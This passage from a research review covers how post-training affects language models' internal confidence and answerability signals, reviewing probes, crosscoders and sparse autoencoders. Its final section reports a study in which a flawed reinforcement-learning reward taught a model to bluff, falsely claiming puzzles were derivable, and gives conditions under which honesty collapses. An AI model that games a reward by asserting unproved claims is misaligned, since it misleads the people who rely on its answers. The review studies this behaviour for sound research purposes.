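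Next they took questions that the model had answered wrongly and made a second version of each conversation, with the correct answer in place of the model's. They kept the cases in which this swap sharply lowered the confidence gap. To estimate how much each connection between two components contributed to the gap, they multiplied the change in the connection's signal after the swap by the gap's sensitivity to that signal. In the Qwen model, the 3,000 highest-scoring connections made up less than 0.6% of the total, but removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of the gap. The important components were mostly feed-forward layers late in the network and were largely the same across question sets.

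A control experiment on the Qwen model explains why inserting the correct answer lowers confidence. Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with four different things.

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Average change in the confidence gap | Top ten components in common with the main result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another name for the correct answer | −8.24 | 9 |
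| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | −8.68 | 7 |

In these cases, the model's confidence fell whenever its own answer was replaced, whether or not the replacement was right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it is placed in the assistant's turn. Here every answer was in the assistant's turn, and the model was still more confident in the one it had generated. Kumaran (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, based on experiments in which models rated an answer and then chose whether to commit to it or abstain.

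The circuit's insensitivity to correctness results partly from how Zhao and colleagues selected their cases, because they left out questions on which inserting the correct answer raised confidence. When they traced those questions separately, none of the ten most important components were in the main circuit. The main circuit therefore doesn't account for everything that determines stated confidence, and the models may have other components that respond to correct answers.

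Adjusting ten components reduced calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model. But correcting the stated numbers directly worked at least as well. Across four combinations of model and question set, fitting one scale and one offset (Platt scaling) left errors of 0.008 to 0.036, compared with 0.020 to 0.103 for the best steering. Temperature scaling alone left an error of more than 0.24 in three of the four. This would be expected if much of the overconfidence is an offset, which dividing by a temperature can't remove. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether their intervention also helped the models separate right answers from wrong ones.

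They suggest that post-training may have strengthened this circuit, but they leave a comparison of training stages to future work. Base models already contain a direction that controls stated confidence, so at least part of the circuit could predate post-training.

### Answerability after supervised fine-tuning

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, used the same probe before and after further training, but it tested whether a question was answerable rather than the model's confidence in its answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions, and it became much less willing to say "I don't know". The probe, fitted before the fine-tuning, separated answerable questions from ones with false premises, such as why whales lay eggs in trees. It still had a high AUROC when they applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned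 model. They conclude that the model still recognized the limits of its knowledge and had lost only the ability to express this.

Shi and colleagues call the original model the "base LLM", but it is an instruct model that had already been post-trained. The further training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with no reward. The result therefore shows that answerability can survive a narrow round of SFT, but it doesn't show what happens when a base model is post-trained.

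As further evidence, they note that 60 gradient steps on examples of "I don't know" restored much of the lost honesty. A model can improve on such a test simply by refusing more questions of every kind, however. One of the comparison methods reached an F1 score of 67% at identifying questions with false premises, even though the model refused them only 2 percentage points more often than the answerable ones. (If the two kinds are equally common, refusing everything also gives an F1 score of 67%.)

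Their own method resets selected neurons to their weights from before the fine-tuning. On the false-premise questions, it raised F1 from 57% to 68%, but the difference between the two refusal rates fell from 23 points to 18. On this benchmark, which they also used for the probes, the reset mainly made the model more likely to refuse questions of either kind. The difference widened on the other four benchmarks, so the model became better at choosing which of those questions to refuse. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons produced almost two thirds of the average F1 gain, so the ability to refuse doesn't seem to depend only on the selected neurons.

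The probe may also transfer simply because a question's wording can reveal whether it has an answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested how well wording predicts this on SelfAware, a benchmark whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. A classifier that used only which words each question contained had an AUROC of 0.87, while probes on the hidden states of five instruction-tuned models reached 0.97 to 0.99.

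On CREPE, a set of real questions from one Reddit forum, the text classifier's AUROC fell to 0.59 and the probes' to between 0.69 and 0.73. Hidden states therefore contain some information about false premises beyond the choice of words, but far less than the near-perfect scores on SelfAware suggest. Shi and colleagues report no text-only result alongside their main probe results, so we don't know how much of the transfer comes from wording.

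Fine-tuning can also confound probes trained to distinguish an honest model's hidden states from those of a version trained to give wrong answers. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that such probes succeed in most of the models tested, but that fine-tuning on unrelated data also produces a fairly strong linearly detectable change. The probes may therefore detect only that the model was fine-tuned. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem because their probe compares questions within one model.

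Even a perfect answerability probe would reveal little about whether the model's answers are correct. Wagner measured both answerability and correctness on SelfAware, using hidden states from before the answer and the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

| AUROC | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability, from hidden state | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
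| Answerability, from output probabilities | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Correctness, from hidden state | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Correctness, from output probabilities | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The answerability direction placed wrong answers to answerable questions close to right ones. To check that the labels did not cause this, Wagner trained the direction without any wrongly answered questions. It still placed wrong answers close to right ones, separating them with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. Training the model could therefore remove its correctness direction but preserve its answerability direction, or the reverse.

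The correctness rows supply part of what Miao and Ungar left out by showing that an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B contains a linearly readable signal for whether its answer will be right. But the test sets were small, with wide margins of error, and the model's output probabilities ranked answers nearly as well. Wagner tested no base models, so the table can't show whether post-training preserved, weakened or improved this signal.

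The evidence that instruct models fail to use information in their hidden states is better for false premises. When Wagner told the Llama model to point out any false assumption, it objected to 74% of the false premises in CREPE but also to 57% of the sound questions. When a probe decided which questions came with that instruction, the model objected to fewer false premises (42%), but its objections to sound questions fell more, to 14%.

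### Probes that fail on a new dataset

A correctness probe can also fail after fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA in 11 models, reaching AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on that benchmark. When they tested eight of the models on three other question sets without refitting the probes, AUROCs averaged only 0.39 to 0.66. Probes refitted on each new set worked much better, so the information was usually present along another direction.

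On another dataset, the TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, mostly well below chance, while probes refitted on that dataset reached 0.99. The original and refitted probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.08. If a researcher had fitted a probe on a base model with TruthfulQA and tested it on a post-trained model with the other dataset, post-training would have appeared to reorganize the representation. Changing the prompt format between the two models, for example by using a chat template for only one of them, creates the same risk.

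Training on several datasets at once reduces the problem. When Cho and colleagues trained probes this way and tested them on a held-out dataset, the average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models but stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 in three GPT-2 base models. Every base model in the study was also smaller than every instruction-tuned one, so this difference isn't evidence that instruction tuning creates a more general correctness direction. The probes also evaluate supplied answers, which makes them closer to truth probes than to measures of a model's confidence in its own answers.

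Cho and colleagues also found that the advantage of hidden states over outputs depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA's misconceptions, the Qwen2 7B model's own probability that an answer was true had an AUROC of 0.48, while a simple classifier on its hidden states reached 0.93. On the three ordinary question sets, the model's own probability did about as well as the classifier. The gap on misconceptions is therefore a poor guide to the gap on other questions.

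### A forecaster trained by reinforcement learning

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) probed Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that answers questions about future events from retrieved news articles and states a probability that its answer is right. Its developers trained it from Qwen3 8B with a method based on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Qwen3 8B is already a post-trained reasoning model, so this training also began well after pretraining.

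Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether its forecast would be right. They tried every layer, several positions in the model's reasoning and three ways of combining hidden states across many tokens. They then compared their chosen probe with the model's stated probability on 3,020 forecasts.

| | Probe | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.756 | 0.758 |
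| Calibration error | 0.044 | 0.093 |

On this test the two scores ranked forecasts equally well, although the title suggests that the model has knowledge it doesn't express. The scores differed in calibration. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe had an advantage because it was fitted to labels showing which forecasts were right. Correcting the stated probabilities with the same kind of labels could remove much of their error without changing their order. The comparison is therefore consistent with a readout that preserves the ranking of forecasts but distorts their probabilities.

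The probe may partly detect whether the articles contained the answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and about 30% of the time when they didn't. Detecting this difference could account for part of the AUROC of about 0.76 that probes had at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning.

In two larger general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, probes ranked forecasts better than stated probabilities did. The probes had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78, and the stated probabilities had 0.67 and 0.69. After removing forecasts whose reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability, the difference was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air. Reinforcement learning on forecasts may have taught Eternis-Forecaster to use information that is missing from the GLM models' stated probabilities. But the comparison can't show what that training changed, because these are different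 models and Sarfati and colleagues didn't apply a probe trained on Qwen3 8B to the forecaster.

One study compared Qwen3 8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers to math problems and well-calibrated stated confidence. Separate probes, fitted on each model just before the final answer, predicted correctness on harder competition problems with an AUROC of 0.894 before training and 0.929 after. The best output-based score, which used token probabilities, rose from 0.752 to 0.865. The correctness signal evidently remained readable, and the output became much better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

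However, refitting a probe can't show whether the direction stayed the same or was reorganized. Sarfati and colleagues also warn against concluding from the similar scores that training left the representation unchanged, because the problems they used to fit the second probe overlap with the model's reinforcement learning data.

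## Shared feature dictionaries for base and chat models

A linear probe can find only a property that a researcher has labeled in advance. If post-training gave a model a new internal signal for doubt, a truth probe trained on the base model could miss it. Dictionary methods break hidden states down into thousands of features without using labels. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to and whether both models have it.

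The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Tam used to count active political features. It approximates a hidden state as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of dictionary vectors,

h ≈ b + Σ f_j d_j

where d_j is a fixed direction for feature j, and f_j is zero or a positive number that gives the feature's activation on the current token. A small encoder network computes the activations from h. Training makes the approximation as accurate as possible while keeping nearly all activations at zero. A typical dictionary has tens of thousands of features, with about 100 active on any one token. Because so few are active at once, many of them respond to something recognizable, such as Python code.

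### One code for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a version that reads several hidden states at once, called a crosscoder. They designed it to follow features through the layers of one model, then also used it to compare two models. To compare a base model with its chat version, both models process the same text, and the encoder reads their hidden states at the same layer and token:

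f_j = max( 0, e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + c_j )

This gives one list of activations for both models. Each model then has its own dictionary vectors, which turn the shared activations back into an approximation (ĥ) of that model's hidden state:

ĥ_base = b_base + Σ f_j d_j,base

ĥ_chat = b_chat + Σ f_j d_j,chat

Training minimizes the two squared errors plus a penalty, called an L1 penalty, that favors sparse activations and short vectors:

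‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j ( ‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖ )

The penalty uses the sum of the two vectors' lengths, not the length of the single vector formed by joining them. If the chat vector has length 1, a base vector of length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum but would add only about 0.005 to the length of the joined vector. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes short vectors toward zero, which is meant to reveal features that only one model has.

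To sort the features, researchers compare the two lengths:

relative norm = ½ [ 1 + ( ‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖ ) / max( ‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖ ) ]

A value of 0.5 means that the vectors are equally long. By the usual cutoffs, a feature is chat-only at 0.9 or more, where the base vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat vector, and base-only at 0.1 or less. It is shared between 0.4 and 0.6, where the shorter vector is at least 80% as long as the longer one. These labels depend only on length, so a shared feature can point in different directions in the two models.

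### Features that only look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty produced 3,176 chat-only features, but the researchers found two ways the penalty can create such features artificially.

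They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and hold its activation at 1. Training minimizes (strength − x)² + λx for each model, where x is the length of that model's vector. The minimum is at x = strength − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the chat vector gets length 0.7 and the base vector gets length 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, and its real contribution to the base model ends up in the reconstruction error.

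The other fault, latent decoupling, splits one concept into two features. A shared feature adds f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) to the penalty. A base-only and a chat-only feature that always fire together add f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖, which is the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues detect both faults with a test called latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiplier β that makes its chat vector best fit the base model's hidden states. They do the same for the chat model's states and divide the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. The test detects shrinkage when run on the reconstruction error and decoupling when run on the reconstruction.

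In a simple case where a concept is either present or absent, β is the concept's strength multiplied by how often it is present when the feature fires. A ratio of 0.3 can therefore mean that the base model represents the concept at full strength on 30% of those inputs, or at 30% strength on all of them. If the concept is a confidence signal, training would have changed which questions trigger it in the first case, and only amplified it in the second.

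Minder and colleagues' remedy is BatchTopK training, which replaces the L1 penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features. Training scores each feature's activation on each input by multiplying it by the summed lengths of the feature's two vectors. It keeps the activations with the highest scores across a batch, an average of 100 per input, and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a concept into two features now counts twice toward the limit, and no penalty shrinks a short vector that helps the reconstruction.

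| Comparison | Features exclusive to the later model, L1 | Of these, spurious | Features exclusive to the later model, BatchTopK | Of these, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base to chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
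| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

A feature counts as spurious here if its ratio exceeds 0.6. The artifacts may also help explain why features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, the chat-only features most affected by the two faults were also the hardest to interpret.

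The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma has 62,373 shared features and only five base-only ones. If post-training had erased a feature for uncertainty, we would expect to find it among the base-only features, so there is little sign of wholesale loss at this layer. But about 11,000 features are not classified as shared, base-only or chat-only, and some shared features differ between the two models. Only 61% of the shared features have base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

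BatchTopK is also biased toward shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues gave each model a separate budget, which produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and did not increase the number of genuine chat-only features.

Only the last row of the table isolates reinforcement learning, and it starts from a distilled reasoning model, not a base model. It suggests that the training added no major new concept at the layer examined, but this is weak evidence about confidence. In the reinforcement learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined, hidden states had barely changed. If the same is true here, a crosscoder would have almost nothing new to reconstruct, even if a small change was enough to shift the model's answers.

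### Chat-only features about truth and knowledge

Several of Gemma's 134 chat-only features concern false or missing information. The table lists their latent scaling ratios for the reconstruction and their ranks among all 134, from most to least specific to the chat model.

| What activates the feature | Ratio | Rank | Share of activations on chat template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states something false | 0.33 | 115 | 16% |
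| The user states something false (a second feature) | 0.22 | 65 | 48% |
| The request leaves out necessary information | 0.38 | 125 | 25% |
| The answer needs information the model can't access | 0.25 | 79 | 39% |

Three of the four rank in the less specific half. The main false-information feature has a ratio of 0.33, which implies that something like it also contributes to the base model's reconstruction, but more weakly or on fewer inputs. This makes sense if detecting a user's false claim depends on the truth direction that Du and colleagues carried over from base models. In that case, post-training might have added only the link between falsehood and a user's message. Comparing the feature's two vectors with a truth direction would test this.

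None of these features measures the model's confidence in its own answer. The feature for inaccessible information reached an activation of 52 on a question about the current price of gold and stayed at zero on a question about what determines that price. It therefore tracks a kind of answerability, which Wagner found to be largely separate from correctness. Minder and colleagues' steering examples use refusal features, so there is less evidence that these four features affect what the model writes.

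The number of chat-only features also depends on the text used to train the crosscoder. About 40% of the 134 fire mainly on the chat template's special tokens. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a smaller L1 crosscoder for the same two models, trained without the official template because the template often broke the base model. That crosscoder had only 265 chat-only features among 16,384, and Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template partly explains the low count. Some chat-only features may therefore reflect the chat model's ability to use template tokens that the base model cannot use, rather than new concepts.

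To measure how much of the chat model's behavior the dictionary captures, Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's hidden states, ran its later layers, and compared the resulting token probabilities with the chat model's usual ones. The probabilities differed greatly when the replacements were unmodified base model states. Using the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat state plus the base model's reconstruction error removed 59% of that difference over full responses and 78% over the first few tokens.

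The reverse swap kept the base model's reconstruction and inserted the chat model's error. Over full responses, this removed slightly more of the difference than swapping in the dictionary's features had. So the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder fails to explain carries at least as much chat-specific behavior as all the crosscoder's features together. A change in confidence could easily be in that part.

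### Base dictionaries on chat models

A simpler test is to apply an SAE trained only on a base model to the chat model, much as researchers do with a frozen probe. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in an early study, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. They replaced a layer's hidden states with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive ability remained. Tsatsos reports that the base model's SAE recovered 98.85% of the loss on the Mistral 7B chat model, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself.

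These percentages make the dictionaries look better than they are, because 0% is the performance with the layer's output deleted, which is disastrous. If deletion raised the loss from 3 to 13, the base dictionary's 98.85% recovery would still leave the loss 0.115 above normal. The chat dictionary, which is the fair comparison, would leave it 0.099 above normal, so the base dictionary is nearly as good.

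Base-model dictionaries did not always transfer cleanly to chat models. Kissane and colleagues had to exclude tokens with unusually large hidden states, such as the start-of-text marker, until they trained the Mistral dictionary a little more on the chat model. The base dictionary failed altogether on the first version of Gemma 2B. They attribute this to an unusually large difference between the chat model's weights and the base model's.

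Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. Both effects were minimal for Qwen2.5, perhaps because its base models had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

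Good transfer could mean only that the two models' hidden states are nearly identical. To test this, Galichin and colleagues gave both models the same web text and kept the 13% to 17% or so of tokens on which their hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the features active in the two models overlapped by only 10% to 50%, measured as the number active in both divided by the number active in either. With 100 active features in each model, between 18 and 67 were the same. They call this change feature drift, meaning that the base model's features remain useful for describing the chat model but fire on different inputs.

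The evidence for drift is good, but it doesn't show that existing features account for all the differences between the models. On the selected tokens, the dictionary's error was 30% to 70% as large as the error from using the base model's state in place of the chat model's. Some of the low overlap also follows from selecting tokens on which the models differ. A sparse code can also exaggerate small changes, because a feature that barely crosses the cutoff switches between absent and active. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) ranks features by how often fine-tuning flips them, yet reports that the raw hidden states remain highly aligned.

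Galichin and colleagues ran a causal test of refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 base-dictionary features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined their vectors to approximate its refusal direction. Removing the combined direction cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%. When they instead picked features by their activity in the base model, the share fell only to about 70%. The two sets had only five features in common. The chat model therefore seems to use directions the base model already had, but to activate them on different requests. However, the combined direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained.

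Minder and colleagues found a similar pattern in their L1 crosscoder, which contained 109 pairs of features, one base-only and one chat-only, with nearly the same direction. Some pairs were a single concept split in two and fired together, but about 60% fired mainly in different contexts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that now fires on new inputs. Another crosscoder study, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, concludes that supervised fine-tuning for reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses base-only ones.

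If the features that track uncertainty drift in this way, finding all of them intact in the chat model would not show that its uncertainty is unchanged. Their directions would be the same, but different questions would activate them, as in hypothesis 2.

### Features for known and unknown entities

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest example of a base model's self-knowledge influencing a chat model. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

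They then searched SAEs trained on the base models for features that fire on the last token of a name. Each feature's score was the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse. To find general features, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one fires on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The features also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

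Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat model with these base-model features while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. It normally refused some of them. Adding the direction for unknown entities made it refuse almost all of them, and made it claim not to know about a famous basketball player. Adding the direction for known entities reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led it to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. For comparison, they also steered with ten random features.

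The added vectors were about twice as long as a typical hidden state, so steering alone might show only what the chat model does under extreme conditions. A second experiment, which edited the chat model's weights so that no component could write to the direction for unknown entities, is more persuasive. Refusals fell sharply, so the unedited model must have been using that direction when it declined to answer. Results for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

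They also found part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact about an entity, certain attention heads in later layers move the fact from the entity's name to the end of the question. The direction for unknown entities reduces these heads' attention to the name, so it can affect the answer itself as well as whether the model gives one.

Here chat training appears to have connected an existing signal to the new behavior of saying "I don't know". Unlike probe transfer, this shows that the chat model uses the signal. But recognizing a name is only one part of confidence, since a model can correctly identify Michael Jordan and still get his birth year wrong. Ferrando and colleagues report other features that predict wrong answers and seem to represent uncertainty, but the steering results for known and unknown entities don't show that those features survive chat training.

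The feature selection method also favors a yes-or-no signal. It excludes entities that fell between known and unknown, and it scores each feature by whether it is active, not how strongly. These features may therefore not carry graded confidence.

Fine-tuning can also rearrange a model's representations of entities. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracked hidden states during supervised fine-tuning for entities left out of the training data, and found that these states changed position relative to one another. A recognition feature could remain after fine-tuning but fire on somewhat different names, so transfer needs testing on individual entities as well as on average.

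### Graded confidence in a shared code

Crosscoders have a more basic limitation for studying calibration. Both models receive the same activation for each feature on each input. The consequences are easiest to see by applying one truth probe, with weights w, to both models. Write ε for the part of each hidden state that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. The difference between the chat model's probe score and the base model's is then

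w · (b_chat − b_base) + Σ f_j w · (d_j,chat − d_j,base) + w · (ε_chat − ε_base).

The first term is the same for every claim, so a uniform offset in the truth score can appear there rather than in any feature. If a single feature represents truth, the second term can also describe uniform compression. A chat vector 30% as long as the base vector would shrink every difference along that feature to 30% of its size. But a single shared feature can't represent an increase in confidence on one question and a decrease on another. Suppose the two models' internal confidence signals have these strengths on three questions.

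| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's signal | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chat model's signal | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Best fit with one shared feature | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The chat model reverses the order of questions 2 and 3. The shared feature assigns both models the same score for both questions, so the whole disagreement becomes reconstruction error. The crosscoder could represent the disagreement exactly by adding a base-only feature that fires on question 2 and a chat-only feature that fires on question 3. But then a researcher would see two new features where the models use the same direction with different strengths.

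A shift confined to one topic can also be hidden in a feature that appears to be shared. For example, a feature for historical atrocities might have a vector of length 10 in the base model and, in the chat model, gain a component of length 1 along the truth direction, perpendicular to the original vector. Claims about atrocities would then move toward "true", as they did in Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned models. But the feature's relative norm would still be 0.50 and the cosine similarity between its two vectors would be 0.995, so it would count as shared and unchanged under any standard summary.

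Another weakness of relative norms is that they measure what a feature contributes to each reconstruction, not which hidden state determines its activation. *fmxcoders* shows that in crosscoders trained across layers, vector lengths were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers on average effectively determined each feature's activation. In a crosscoder for two models, a confidence feature could similarly depend mostly on the chat model's state and still have a long vector for the base model.

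Small changes between the base and chat models are the most likely to be left in the crosscoder's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder explains about 88% of the variance in hidden states, and training favors whatever most reduces the unexplained variance. The difference between 60% and 90% confidence may account for very little variance, even if it matters a lot for calibration. Researchers could check this by applying a correctness probe to each model's full hidden state and to its reconstruction. If the probe ranks answers well on the full state but poorly on the reconstruction, the crosscoder has lost the signal the comparison was meant to examine.

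Encoding each model separately with one fixed dictionary gives each model its own feature activations instead of shared ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this for successive checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run. It defines a feature's drift as the change in its average activation over all examples, and also tracks how often the feature fires. Averaging can still hide the relevant change, because drift is zero if a feature's activation rises on half of the questions and falls equally on the other half. Since each model is encoded separately, researchers can also compare activations question by question and test whether the feature now predicts which answers are right better or worse than before.

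## Reinforcement learning runs with a probe fitted beforehand

Most of the post-trained models discussed so far went through several different training stages, on data their developers haven't fully published. If a probe gives different results on such a model and its base model, any of those stages could be the cause. In a controlled run, researchers choose the starting model and the reward, fit a probe before training, and apply it to the same questions afterwards. These runs are therefore the closest available test of what reinforcement learning itself does to a model's internal states.

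When the reward favors correct answers, the model's answer and the truth match, so a probe could be tracking either. Finding out which one it tracks requires a reward that favors false answers to questions the model can answer correctly.

### A reward for unproved claims

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) introduces such a reward. Its main task uses logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language. Each puzzle lists some facts, some if-then rules over 20 symbols, and a goal. Suppose p1 and p2 are facts, one rule derives p3 from p1 and p2 together, and a second rule derives p4 from p3. Then the goal p4 is derivable. If the second rule instead derives p4 from p6, which no fact or rule supports, the goal is underivable.

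They made every underivable puzzle by changing one symbol in a derivable one. The two versions have the same facts, number of rules and length, so the wording should not help a probe much. However, they did not report a text-only baseline to check this.

The model either answers DERIVABLE and gives a proof, or answers UNDERIVABLE and lists everything that does follow from the facts. A program checks the proof or the list.

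| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| DERIVABLE, with a valid proof | 1 |
| DERIVABLE, without a valid proof | b (0.6 in these runs) |
| UNDERIVABLE, with a valid list | r (varied between runs) |
| UNDERIVABLE, with an invalid list | 0 |

The reward for unproved claims is a deliberate flaw that imitates a problem in code review. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so a reward based on tests favors calling a buggy program correct whenever the tests miss the bug. On an underivable puzzle, the answer DERIVABLE is false but always receives the reward b. Bottman and Oblomkov call this answer a bluff.

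Their starting model was Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with further SFT on 11,700 solved puzzles. They call this post-trained model the base. On puzzles with proofs two levels deep, it recognized 99% of the underivable ones before reinforcement learning. They then ran GRPO for 100 or 160 steps, with eight sampled answers per puzzle. They left out the division by the group's standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence.

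### When GRPO teaches bluffing

Let p be the share of the model's UNDERIVABLE answers to underivable puzzles that come with a valid list. On these puzzles, a bluff earns b for certain, and an honest attempt earns pr on average. In a GRPO group of n answers that includes k bluffs, the expected advantages (rewards minus the group's average) are

bluff: (n − k)(b − pr) / n

honest attempt: k(pr − b) / n

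so the update favors bluffing whenever b is greater than pr. The starting model's p was 0.77. With b = 0.6 and r = 0.466, an honest attempt earns 0.36 on average. If two of eight answers are bluffs, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.18 and each honest attempt −0.06. By this calculation, honesty should survive only if the payoff ratio pr/b is above 1. Here it is 0.6.

The calculation leaves out the derivable puzzles, where DERIVABLE is the right answer. Training on them also makes the model more likely to write DERIVABLE, and this effect spills over onto the underivable puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest only if

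p̃ r / b > 1 + κ, with κ = s · W_o c / (W_t b).

p̃ is the success rate weighted toward puzzles on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t and W_o are the sums of h(1 − h) over underivable and derivable puzzles, where h is the model's probability of answering UNDERIVABLE, and they measure how unsettled the verdicts are. c is how much more reward the right verdict on a derivable puzzle earns than the wrong one, about 1 in this task. The coupling s is how strongly an update on one kind of puzzle moves verdicts on the other kind, relative to how strongly an update on underivable puzzles moves verdicts on underivable puzzles.

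They estimated the coupling s from the gradients of the verdict's log-odds and got 1.03 for the starting model. With W_o/W_t at 1.57, the right-hand side starts at about 3.7. Because s is so close to 1, the first updates under this reward move the log-odds of every puzzle by nearly the same amount, much as adding an offset to the output would.

The model soon settles on DERIVABLE for the derivable puzzles, which shrinks κ. After 11 to 18 steps, the condition begins to hold in runs slightly above the threshold. Accordingly, runs at payoff ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%.

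The spillover also occurs in the other direction. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the payoff ratio to 3 on a similar task with Python programs, two code models started labeling about half of the correct programs as buggy.

The honest answers disappeared when the ratio was far enough below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.80, one run was 85% honest after 20 steps, 1% after 40 and 0% after 60. The model then answered DERIVABLE to almost everything.

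Just below the threshold, a run could recover if the model got better at writing valid lists before it stopped attempting them. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs dipped and recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. Bottman and Oblomkov compared them with four "lottery" runs, which ignored the list and rewarded UNDERIVABLE answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. All four collapsed. Across seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse.

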